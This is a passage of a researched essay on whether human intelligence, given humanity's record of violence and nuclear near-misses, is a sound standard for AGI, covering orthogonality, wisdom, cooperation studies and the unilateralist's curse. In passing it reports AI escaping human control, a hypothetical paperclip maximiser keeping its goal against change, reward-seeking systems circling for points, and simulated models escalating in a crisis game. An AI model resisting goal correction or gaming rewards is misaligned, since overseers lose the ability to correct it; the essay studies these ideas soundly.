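The same reasoning applies to the planet. Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A nuclear superpower might be able to do this, but no one could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. The philosopher John Harris objects that a good person could save the world just as quickly by killing whoever was about to destroy it. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would save the world only until the next threat.

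Harris also cited vaccines, since eradicating a disease permanently prevents deaths from it. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a World Health Organization programme eradicated it between 1967 and 1977. Persson and Savulescu respond that the programme took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas releasing the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. They are probably right, but the programme is also one of the best examples of successful worldwide cooperation.

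Persson and Savulescu worry most about how many people will acquire destructive power. They expect that perhaps millions of people will have it this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism, whereas only a few states had it in the twentieth. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using such a weapon in a given year, and acted independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would, so even an almost entirely peaceful population could face this risk.

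Nearly all drivers could kill pedestrians, but almost none try, so the ease of causing harm doesn't show how often people choose to cause it. Persson and Savulescu attribute much of this kind of safety to laws, other institutions, and moral codes that forbid killing more firmly than they require helping. They think these traditional means are probably not enough, and recommend looking for drugs or genetic methods that would make people more moral. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris replies that moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking.

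Persson and Savulescu's account, like Lorenz's, relies on the idea that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that the origin of a disposition matters less than whether it is undesirable today and whether people can change it. People evolved in small bands and now live in cities of millions, so their ancestry can't completely determine how well they restrain themselves.

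### The record of violence and restraint

The history of killing doesn't suggest that humans began with unusually little restraint compared with their relatives, though they come from a fairly violent branch of the mammal family tree. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) compiled causes of death for more than 1,000 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. They then predicted the human share from humans' place in the family tree. The prediction was about 2 per cent, close to the level they found in prehistoric bands and tribes.

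*A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* treats the idea of a peaceful human past as disproved, because researchers have found aggression in both prehistoric and modern hunter-gatherer communities. Researchers still dispute how much violence there was and what part it played, but the gap can't be explained just by claiming that farming and property corrupted a gentle species.

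Gómez and colleagues also found that the level of lethal violence changed over history with political organisation. This is evidence of human restraint, because societies change much faster than genes do. Ord sees a marked shift away from accepting violence as a normal part of society, and growing recognition of the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities. He gives much of the credit to reformers and activists, and warns against choosing examples that make history look like steady improvement.

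But a lower rate of killing is compatible with a greater risk of catastrophe. A country might have very few murders and still keep enough missiles on alert to destroy several other countries. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert.

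The total number of nuclear warheads has mostly fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than states deployed new ones. The latest figures, from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), show why the total alone can mislead.

| Estimated warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 | +100 |
| In storage for possible use | 5,702 | 5,733 | +31 |
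| Usable stockpile (deployed and stored) | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| **Total** | **12,241** | **12,187** | **−54** |

The total fell only because states dismantled retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) also puts the rise in the usable stockpile at roughly 130 warheads. One year proves little, especially since all these numbers are approximate, but SIPRI expects the total to start rising too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Three review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a row have ended without an agreed final document.

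Governments still show some restraint, however. When India attacked Pakistani bases in May 2025, including some that probably had nuclear roles, both countries took steps to avoid escalation. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Arms control appears to work, but its gains can be lost if governments don't keep it up.

Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much can depend on a few people. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The temperature on board was at least 45°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have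 been enough to fire it, but this one happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to consent.

The same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. President Kennedy had agreed in advance to attack if this happened, but he changed his mind. American leaders believed that the Soviet Union wouldn't use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. They didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had more than 90 nuclear weapons intended for use against an invasion.

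The people who made these decisions showed restraint under extreme pressure. But Kennedy had been ready to attack without knowing about those weapons, and Arkhipov was there by luck. The crisis is good evidence that individuals can stop a disaster, but it gives little reason to expect that someone in the right place always will.

### Whether a machine would inherit the gap

Even if humans have too little restraint for their power, a machine that matches their abilities needn't share that weakness. A system could get full marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains without human anger, tribal loyalty or fear of disgrace, and without human pity either. Using human performance as a benchmark doesn't require copying human motives.

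Van Belkom suggests in Skeptic that a spider with human-level intelligence would become a "super spider" that builds better webs and catches more prey, rather than behaving like a human. If so, more ability would make an agent better at what it already does, without giving it human restraint or human failings. Sternberg and defenders of the orthogonality thesis disagree on the separate question of whether intelligence itself should improve an agent's aims.

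The claim about inheritance is more convincing if developers copy people, including how they make decisions. Anders's gap would then be a serious concern, because a system that copied human judgement about large numbers of deaths might also copy people's failure to respond to the numbers. Developers might also improve on human judgement, since machines can count victims without growing numb, although a machine that counts victims doesn't necessarily care about them.

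Persson and Savulescu's argument starts from the premise that destroying a complex thing is easier than maintaining it. The premise applies to any agent, human or not, so the argument doesn't depend on copying. A machine with human-level abilities would therefore have more opportunities to do great harm than to do equally great good, and it would need some source of restraint, which tests of ability alone don't check for.

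A machine might also lack the accidental safeguard that humans get from thinking differently from one another. Three officers had to agree before Savitsky could fire, and this helped because Arkhipov didn't think like the other two. Three copies of the same AI system with the same information would be much more likely to agree, so asking all three would add little protection. In this respect, a machine with average human restraint could be more dangerous than a group of people with the same average.

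Some critics think the problem is that machines will obey people, whatever the machines themselves are like. A *Los Angeles Times* article that BrianK shared on the Effective Altruism Forum warns of AI that does what humans want, because "the real danger is us". This argument doesn't rely on the doubtful assumption that machines will resemble people. A powerful tool is enough to widen the gap between people's power and their restraint.

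One reader replied that the article creates a false choice, because nobody can make an AI system compassionate without first controlling how it behaves. The reader is right that control is needed, but it isn't enough if the people in charge want something terrible. In that case, human-level performance matters because of what it lets people do, and it makes little difference whether the machine's mind resembles theirs.

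### One species and eighty years

Humans can show that general intelligence is possible, but showing that it is safe requires more than one example, because safety depends on how often things go wrong. Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence.

That member is also young. Ord notes that mammal species typically last about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. If a million years were scaled to an 80-year human life, humanity would be 16, which he describes as just old enough to get into serious trouble. On the same scale, the 80 years since the first atomic bombs would be a little over two days. Most of the human record therefore comes from a time when people lacked the means to destroy themselves, however unwise they were.

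Those 80 years without nuclear war are weak evidence of how likely it is. If the risk were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of another 100 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 37 per cent |
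| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 90 per cent |

These risks are examples, not estimates. Eighty years without nuclear war would be very surprising if the risk were 5 per cent a year, so the record is decent evidence against a risk that high. It would be unsurprising at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Such a record is about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so someone who began by thinking these two equally probable should now put the chance that the lower one is right at about 67 per cent. It would take about 254 years without nuclear war for the record to be ten times as likely at the lower risk.

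If the annual risk of nuclear war were 0.1 per cent, people would have a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one for another century, but at 1 per cent they would probably fail. Even the lower figure means a risk of nearly 10 per cent per century, about 190 times Sagan's estimate for a civilisation-destroying asteroid. If the true risk were anywhere near that, accepting nuclear weapons in exchange for protection from asteroids would be a bad trade over the next hundred years.

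The real risk of war also varies from year to year. It was surely far higher in October 1962 than in most other months, and a long calm period is weak evidence of how people would handle the next crisis.

A further problem is that only survivors can look back and count the years. If 1,000 planets each had a 1 per cent annual risk of a war that kills everyone, about 447 would still be inhabited after 80 years, and all their inhabitants would find that no such war had ever happened. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, about 923 would still be inhabited, and everyone on them would find the same thing. The inhabitants couldn't tell from their own history which risk they had faced.

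How much this should reduce confidence depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. If they should, survival still favours the lower risk, since more planets would have inhabitants if the risk were low. If they should consider only what a survivor could have seen, the clean record is no evidence about the risk of a war that leaves no survivors. But many nuclear wars would leave survivors, and the calculation still holds for those. Ord thinks a nuclear war could starve billions of people to death, but he thinks only that it might end humanity.

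Near misses help with both problems because a survivor can learn about them and they provide information that the absence of war doesn't. A world that kept the peace easily for 80 years would have different archives from one in which a single naval officer may have prevented a war. Ord reports that the Cuban crisis has looked increasingly dangerous as more documents have come to light. This is a reason to think the risk was higher than the clean record alone would suggest, though near misses are hard to turn into a number.

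The shortage of cases also limits what pessimists can claim. Sagan noticed that Mayr counted the billions of species on Earth without high intelligence, but ignored that Earth had produced an intelligent species with billions of years to spare. Sagan argued that if we can generalise from one planet, intelligence should be common, and if we can't, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion proves nothing about other worlds.

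Humanity's history also can't establish whether general intelligence is safe or usually destroys itself. Humans have survived, but their arsenals and near misses show that one generally intelligent species came close to disaster within a few decades of being able to cause it.

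## Whether destructive use is a failure of intelligence

Near-disasters such as the Cuban crisis count against human intelligence only if a lack of intelligence helped to cause them. A locksmith who burgles houses may be excellent at his job, and his crimes are evidence about his character. But if he ruins the locks he is trying to repair, he is bad at his job. Similarly, terrible things that humans do on purpose are evidence about their character, while actions that defeat their own purposes are evidence of a lack of intelligence. A terrible result may also come from many people each acting sensibly.

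### Ability without aims

The classic case for separating ability from use comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It only shows us how ideas are related and which causes have which effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts or go to market, and if he wanted nothing, the total wouldn't matter to him. Hume concluded that reason alone can't stop anyone from acting either, because only an opposing impulse can resist an impulse. He thought that when people believe reason has overcome a passion, a calm desire, such as kindness to children, has usually overcome a violent one.

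Hume thought a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Otherwise, in his view, it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

Hume's argument protects human intelligence from blame for cruelty but not for blunders. It excuses less of the human record than it seems to, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In October 1962, American leaders considered attacking Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons were there. An attack would have rested on a false belief, which is an error of judgement even by Hume's standard.

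AI researchers adopted a similar separation. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces it to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Later thinkers added probabilities and a numerical measure of how much someone values each outcome. In the field's early decades, researchers came to define a machine as more intelligent the better it chooses actions that are likely to achieve its goals. Russell has also applied this definition to people, in a lecture that McCarty (2021) quotes in *tracking an unattributed quotation*. He calls humans intelligent to the extent that "our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

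By this definition, a dictator who plans a massacre and carries it out efficiently has shown intelligence. This worries Russell, who thinks a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify exactly what they want.

Under this definition, whether the human record shows intelligence depends on whose objectives count. Russell's concept of an agent covers nations and corporations as well as individuals. If humanity were a single agent that wanted to survive, building thousands of nuclear warheads would look like a poor strategy. But no one makes decisions for humanity as a whole, and each government may be pursuing its own security competently. Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with an individual person, so humanity's collective failures are weak evidence about the ability those definitions measure.

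The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the separation to all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom makes a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

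Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning.

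The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate people without a separate desire. Even if believing an act is wrong could motivate an agent by itself, the agent could have a stronger desire that always overrode that motivation, or it could be very intelligent and never acquire the belief.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle how intelligence should be defined. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends the thesis but says the word "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "instrumental rationality" instead. If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, having a terrible goal can't be a failure of intelligence. But someone who thinks intelligence includes more than this skill can agree with Bostrom that the skill is compatible with terrible goals, and still count those goals as a failure of human intelligence.

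The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who start from this claim can end up exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. Similarly, a brilliant person can have monstrous goals, but intelligence and decency might still tend to go together in humans.

### Whether reflection improves goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that human intelligence includes more than skill at reaching goals. They examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity because it would escape human control and could have any goal. They say the claim about control concerns a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given goals without the ability to examine those goals. They conclude that the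 argument fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

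Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program that realizes it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing all humans. To find these strategies, it has to think about much more than the board. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program would never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go.

If general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, some destructive acts are failures to use it. An official who skilfully organises a massacre without ever asking whether it should happen is one example. But people have this ability, and they built nuclear arsenals anyway. Müller and Cannon claim only that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

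The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, doubts that reflection would often change a superintelligent machine's goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is its current goal. It therefore compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more.

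Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees to protect ecosystems instead. The paperclip maker gives up its goal, but only because doing so produces more paperclips.

Häggström suggests that humans may change their goals so readily because they are confused. They often don't know what they ultimately want, so they try different aims and are easily influenced by others. On this view, a machine that never changed its goals would not be less intelligent than a person who changed theirs.

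But the paperclip maker has a single goal, while people have many, which often conflict, and can use some of these goals to criticise the rest. A factory owner who values both fairness and profit may realise that her profits depend on cheating her workers, and start paying them properly. The same process can make someone worse. A ruler who values both mercy and power may realise that mercy is weakening his hold on the country, and become ruthless. Reflection can make a person's goals more consistent, but whether it improves them depends on which goals were stronger to begin with.

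Müller and Cannon give a reason not to rely on reflection for safety. They think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept this view. They add that extinction need not involve harming anyone.

Reflection would be more dependable if there were moral truths that didn't depend on anyone's goals, if intelligent agents could discover them, and if accepting them necessarily motivated those agents. Dung considers this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, citing a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of philosophers specialising in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation.

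Dung argues that even a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, yet have no desire to follow it. Philosophers who insist on the link would say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements when he calls something wrong. Their description wouldn't change what he might do, and a machine could likewise write that killing is wrong and then kill people.

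Dung attributes a different defence of reflection to the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other, so a system with high general intelligence would tend to learn both. Dung replies that a system can understand morality without caring about it. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to make a system skilled at pursuing almost any reward. Some systems, for example, learn to collect points in a video game by going round in circles forever.

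Dung accepts that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans. Railton's suggestion could therefore be wrong about machines and still matter for the human record of destructive use. If children's moral learning and other learning support each other, some cruelty comes partly from a lack of understanding. A lack of understanding is unlikely to explain nuclear arsenals, though, because some of the best-educated people in the world helped build them.

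### Wisdom

Some psychologists study good judgement about how to live as a separate ability, which they call wisdom. In *Wisdom*, Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger (2000) describe a method in which people think aloud about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers. A high score requires knowledge of human life and an awareness that people have different values and that nobody can be sure how things will turn out.

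*A Route to Well-Being* (Igor Grossmann and colleagues, 2013) assessed how a random sample of Americans reasoned about social conflicts. People who reasoned more wisely tended to be more satisfied with their lives and to have better relationships, while intelligence was not associated with well-being. This suggests that tests of wise reasoning and tests of intelligence measure different things, though the correlation doesn't show that wise reasoning made people happier.

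Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had been unfaithful than about the same problem in their own relationship. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own situation as an outsider would. They had the ability to reason wisely but didn't use it when their own interests were involved. A government in a dispute with a rival is in much the same position.

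If wisdom is a separate ability, an AGI test could include it, and humans would be a weaker standard on that part. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten domains, but wisdom is not one of them, so a system could get full marks on their test and still give terrible advice about whether to start a war.

### Cognitive ability and cooperation

Experiments can show whether people who reason better also treat one another better. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

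When the game is repeated, cooperating can bring more points than betrayal. Suppose each round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, and players never cooperate again with someone who has betrayed them. Two players who keep cooperating get 3 points a round for an average of four rounds, or 12 points each. A player who betrays the other at the start gets 5 points and then an average of 3 more, for a total of 8. If the chance of another round is only 25 per cent, cooperating brings an average of 4 points and betrayal about 5.3.

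Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined the results of repeated games run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The study compared universities, not individual students, and universities with higher scores may also differ in other ways that affect cooperation, such as how well the students know one another.

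Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups that differed in one trait but were otherwise very similar. Intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run, especially when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but their effects soon faded.

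*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment that shows how the difference develops. In Heidelberg, 214 people took a test of 36 visual puzzles and came back on another day to play up to 42 repeated games with changing partners. Some played in groups of people with similar scores, and others in mixed groups. After every round, there was a 75 per cent chance of playing another with the same partner.

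Intelligence made no significant difference to whether players cooperated in the first round. The high-scoring groups then learned to cooperate almost all the time, while the low-scoring groups learned more slowly and never cooperated as often. During the first 20 games, the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 per cent less often than the mixed groups, and the high-scoring groups about 10 per cent more often. After that, the high-scoring and mixed groups cooperated about equally often, but the low-scoring groups still cooperated less.

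In mixed groups, the more intelligent players were less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies, which makes harsher strategies more worthwhile for everyone. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners.

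*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2018) provides the clearest sign that intelligence was serving the players' own interests. When each game was more likely to end soon, groups with different levels of intelligence cooperated equally often. Intelligent players had apparently learned when cooperation benefited them, as Russell's definition would predict. They would presumably also be good at cooperating with allies to attack someone else.

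These experiments give little reason to think that intelligence would prevent nuclear war. Intelligence gave the high-scoring groups no measurable advantage in the first round. They did better later because they learned from many games, and governments can't learn to avoid nuclear war by fighting it repeatedly.

### Political bias and simulated crises

Good reasoning can also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream can look effective because the largest of the four numbers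 is for users who got better. As expected, people who were better with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and 25 points among those who were not. One explanation is that skilled participants checked the figures carefully only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results, so it is uncertain how much numerical skill increases bias.

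If the result holds, whether this bias is a failure of intelligence depends on the person's goal. One person's view of gun control has almost no effect on the law, but disagreeing with friends can put those friendships at risk. Someone who wants to keep their friends may therefore be reasoning quite effectively, but the same reasoning is bad if they want to know whether the ban works. When millions of people protect their friendships in this way, a country can adopt a policy that harms all of them.

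*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of 214 national-security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of teams simulated by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts and models broadly agreed about strategy but differed significantly in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated discussions between players, the players agreed with one another unrealistically often.

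Both models are now several generations old, so these results don't show how current systems would behave. They also can't show whether the experts or the models made better decisions, because nobody knows how a fictional crisis would have ended. But the broad agreement between the experts and the models is a reason to doubt that matching human experts would add much restraint. The lack of argument is also worrying, since a team of advisers is useful mainly because its members may disagree.

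### How sensible people produce bad outcomes

A group can do badly even if everyone in it reasons well and means no harm, as happens in a collective action problem. Suppose each of 100 countries can adopt a pollution control that costs it 10 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. If all of them adopt it, each pays 10 units and gains 100. But any one country that doesn't adopt it saves 10 units and loses only 1, so each does better by leaving it to the others. If they all reason this way, nobody gains anything.

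More intelligent governments wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of pollution, because each government already understands its situation correctly. Greater intelligence could help them design a good treaty that punishes countries for polluting, but it wouldn't give every country a reason to adopt the treaty, since each would still prefer to let others pay for enforcing it.

Unlike countries in a collective action problem, the people affected by the unilateralist's curse all want the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), includes an example in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. He means well, but his opinion alone decides the outcome because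 nobody can take the information back.

Suppose 50 laboratories could each release something that would do great harm. All of them want to do good, but each has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 hold back is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent.

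Better judgement helps less than one might expect. If every laboratory halved its error rate to 1 per cent, the chance of a release would still be about 39 per cent. Reducing that chance to 2 per cent would require each laboratory to err no more than about once in 2,500 decisions. Requiring several laboratories to agree works much better.

| Laboratories that must favour release before it happens | Chance of a harmful release |
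|---|---|
| 1 | 64 per cent |
| 2 | 26 per cent |
| 3 | 8 per cent |
| 4 | 2 per cent |

If four laboratories must agree, the group is about as safe as a single laboratory acting alone. But the rule can also block a release that would do good, and it depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all 50 relied on copies of the same AI system, the chance of a harmful release would be 2 per cent no matter how many had to agree.

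The calculation resembles the earlier one about a million people with access to terrible weapons, but nobody in these laboratories has bad intentions, so moral education would not remove the danger. Most of the improvement has to come from rules about who can act alone. On the Soviet submarine in 1962, Arkhipov could prevent a launch because three officers had to agree to it.

### Which criticisms of humans survive

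Critics conclude from human destructiveness that human abilities fall short of intelligence, that humans are a dangerous model for a machine, and that human survival so far is weak evidence that general intelligence is safe. The first two conclusions depend partly on what causes the destructiveness.

| Cause of the harm | Do human abilities fall short of intelligence? | Are humans a dangerous model for a machine? |
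|---|---|---|
| Bad aims | Only if intelligence includes having good aims | Yes, if developers copy the aims as well as the abilities |
| Failure to reflect wisely | Only if intelligence includes wisdom | Yes, if developers copy human judgement or test only other abilities |
| False beliefs and poor planning | Yes | Yes, if the machine makes similar mistakes |
| Collective action problems | No, since each person may be reasoning well | Only if many machines or their owners have competing interests |
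| The unilateralist's curse | Barely, since even a small error rate is enough | Yes, if many machines can act alone |

The claim that human abilities fall short of intelligence is strongest when people defeat their own purposes. Such blunders count against human ability under any of these definitions, including Russell's. They justify setting the standard above typical human performance on some tasks, but not denying that humans are generally intelligent. The broader claim that destructive people lack intelligence depends on defining intelligence to include wisdom or good aims, as Sternberg does.

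The concern about using humans as a model applies in more cases, but the remedy differs between them. Developers can avoid copying human aims or test a machine for wisdom. Neither would prevent a collective action problem between well-behaved machines whose owners are competing, or a mistake by one of 50 laboratories. Those risks depend on how many systems there are and what each can do without permission, so testing a single system would not reveal them.

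The claim that human survival is weak evidence of safety doesn't depend on why people have been destructive, because eighty years is a short record whether the danger comes from hatred, poor judgement or badly designed rules. But the cause does affect how far the record can guide predictions about AI, since a machine with different aims and under different rules might be safer or more dangerous than people have been.

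## Which humans set the standard, and how they are measured

"Human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a comparator, the particular humans with whom a system is compared. A machine might match an individual and still fall far short of what people achieve together, such as nuclear arsenals and vaccination programmes, which take thousands of people to produce.

### From the average adult to humanity

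The least demanding standard in common use is the average adult. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the formula for universal intelligence and co-founded DeepMind, used it in a 2023 post that Marcus quotes, defining AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do. A typical adult can't diagnose a heart condition, so a system that can't either could still be AGI in Legg's sense.

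The word "typical" also leaves open how much training the adult has had. Someone who has never played chess will lose to almost anyone who knows the rules, but most adults could play a reasonable game after a month's practice. The choice between untrained and trained adults therefore determines whether the benchmark reflects what people already know or what they can learn.

Comparing a system with an expert in each field is much more demanding, because the system has to match a team rather than one person. The team might include a cardiologist, a barrister, a translator and a structural engineer, each setting the standard in their own field.

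The standard rises again if AI is compared with the best person in each field. ARC Prize, which develops the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". If "a human" includes the most gifted person for each skill, no human meets this definition, because nobody learns every skill as fast as its fastest learner.

Humanity with its tools and institutions is even harder to match, since it includes laboratories, courts and companies whose members check one another's work. Allowing tools also changes the comparison for individuals, because a person who would lose to LeCun's $30 chess gadget can play as well as it does by using it.

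Requirements also become much harder to meet when they apply to every ability at once. Suppose a definition covers ten abilities and requires a system to be in the top tenth of adults in each. If the abilities were independent, a given person's chance of qualifying would be 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. With about eight billion people alive, the chance that nobody met the standard would be about 45 per cent.

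Human abilities tend to correlate. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 620, or 13 million people worldwide, would be in the top tenth in all ten abilities. The standard would still exclude more than 99.8 per cent of people. At a correlation of 0.3 the proportion who met it would be roughly one in 8,600, and if the abilities correlated perfectly it would be one in ten.

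### Whether machines should be more reliable than people

Ordinary people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so there is a good argument that a definition that excludes most of them must be defining something else. Requiring a system to do anything that any human can do asks for more than ordinary human ability, because it includes physics at Einstein's level. Such a definition can also make AGI seem distant when machines have already overtaken most people at many kinds of reasoning. Systems that surpass the best humans are already called superintelligent.

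Legg made a similar complaint in 2023, saying that if people now wanted a bar most humans wouldn't pass, this only showed how much progress AI had made. Marcus replied that Legg had lowered the bar. Humans are terrible at multiplying long numbers, but Marcus expects a calculator to be right every time, not just more often than even the people who are best at arithmetic. He wants an AGI to have reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" and to decline tasks it can't do.

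The calculator example shows what people want from a tool, not what makes a mind general. A calculator is extremely reliable but extremely narrow, and people count as generally intelligent even though they are bad at long multiplication.

Reliability matters if AGI is supposed to do people's jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them, so a fair comparison would count the errors left in the finished work. Marcus's demand that a system should know what it can't do is also reasonable by ordinary human standards, since people asked to summarise a film usually know whether they have seen it.

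A modest standard has a different weakness. Much of what people hope or fear AGI will do, such as making scientific discoveries or designing new weapons, is work that very few humans can do, and a system could pass Legg's test without being able to do any of it. Someone who cares mainly about the effects of such work has a reason to prefer a higher standard, though they could instead keep the modest definition of AGI and use another term for the more capable system.

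Marcus also argued that the AI systems of 2023 didn't meet even Legg's standard. He thought typical humans were much better at handling unusual situations while driving and at learning the rules of a game from a short explanation. Testers could check these claims about performance without agreeing on what AGI means.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's Charter compares AGI with humans doing economically valuable work, but Greg Brockman didn't rely on that comparison when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

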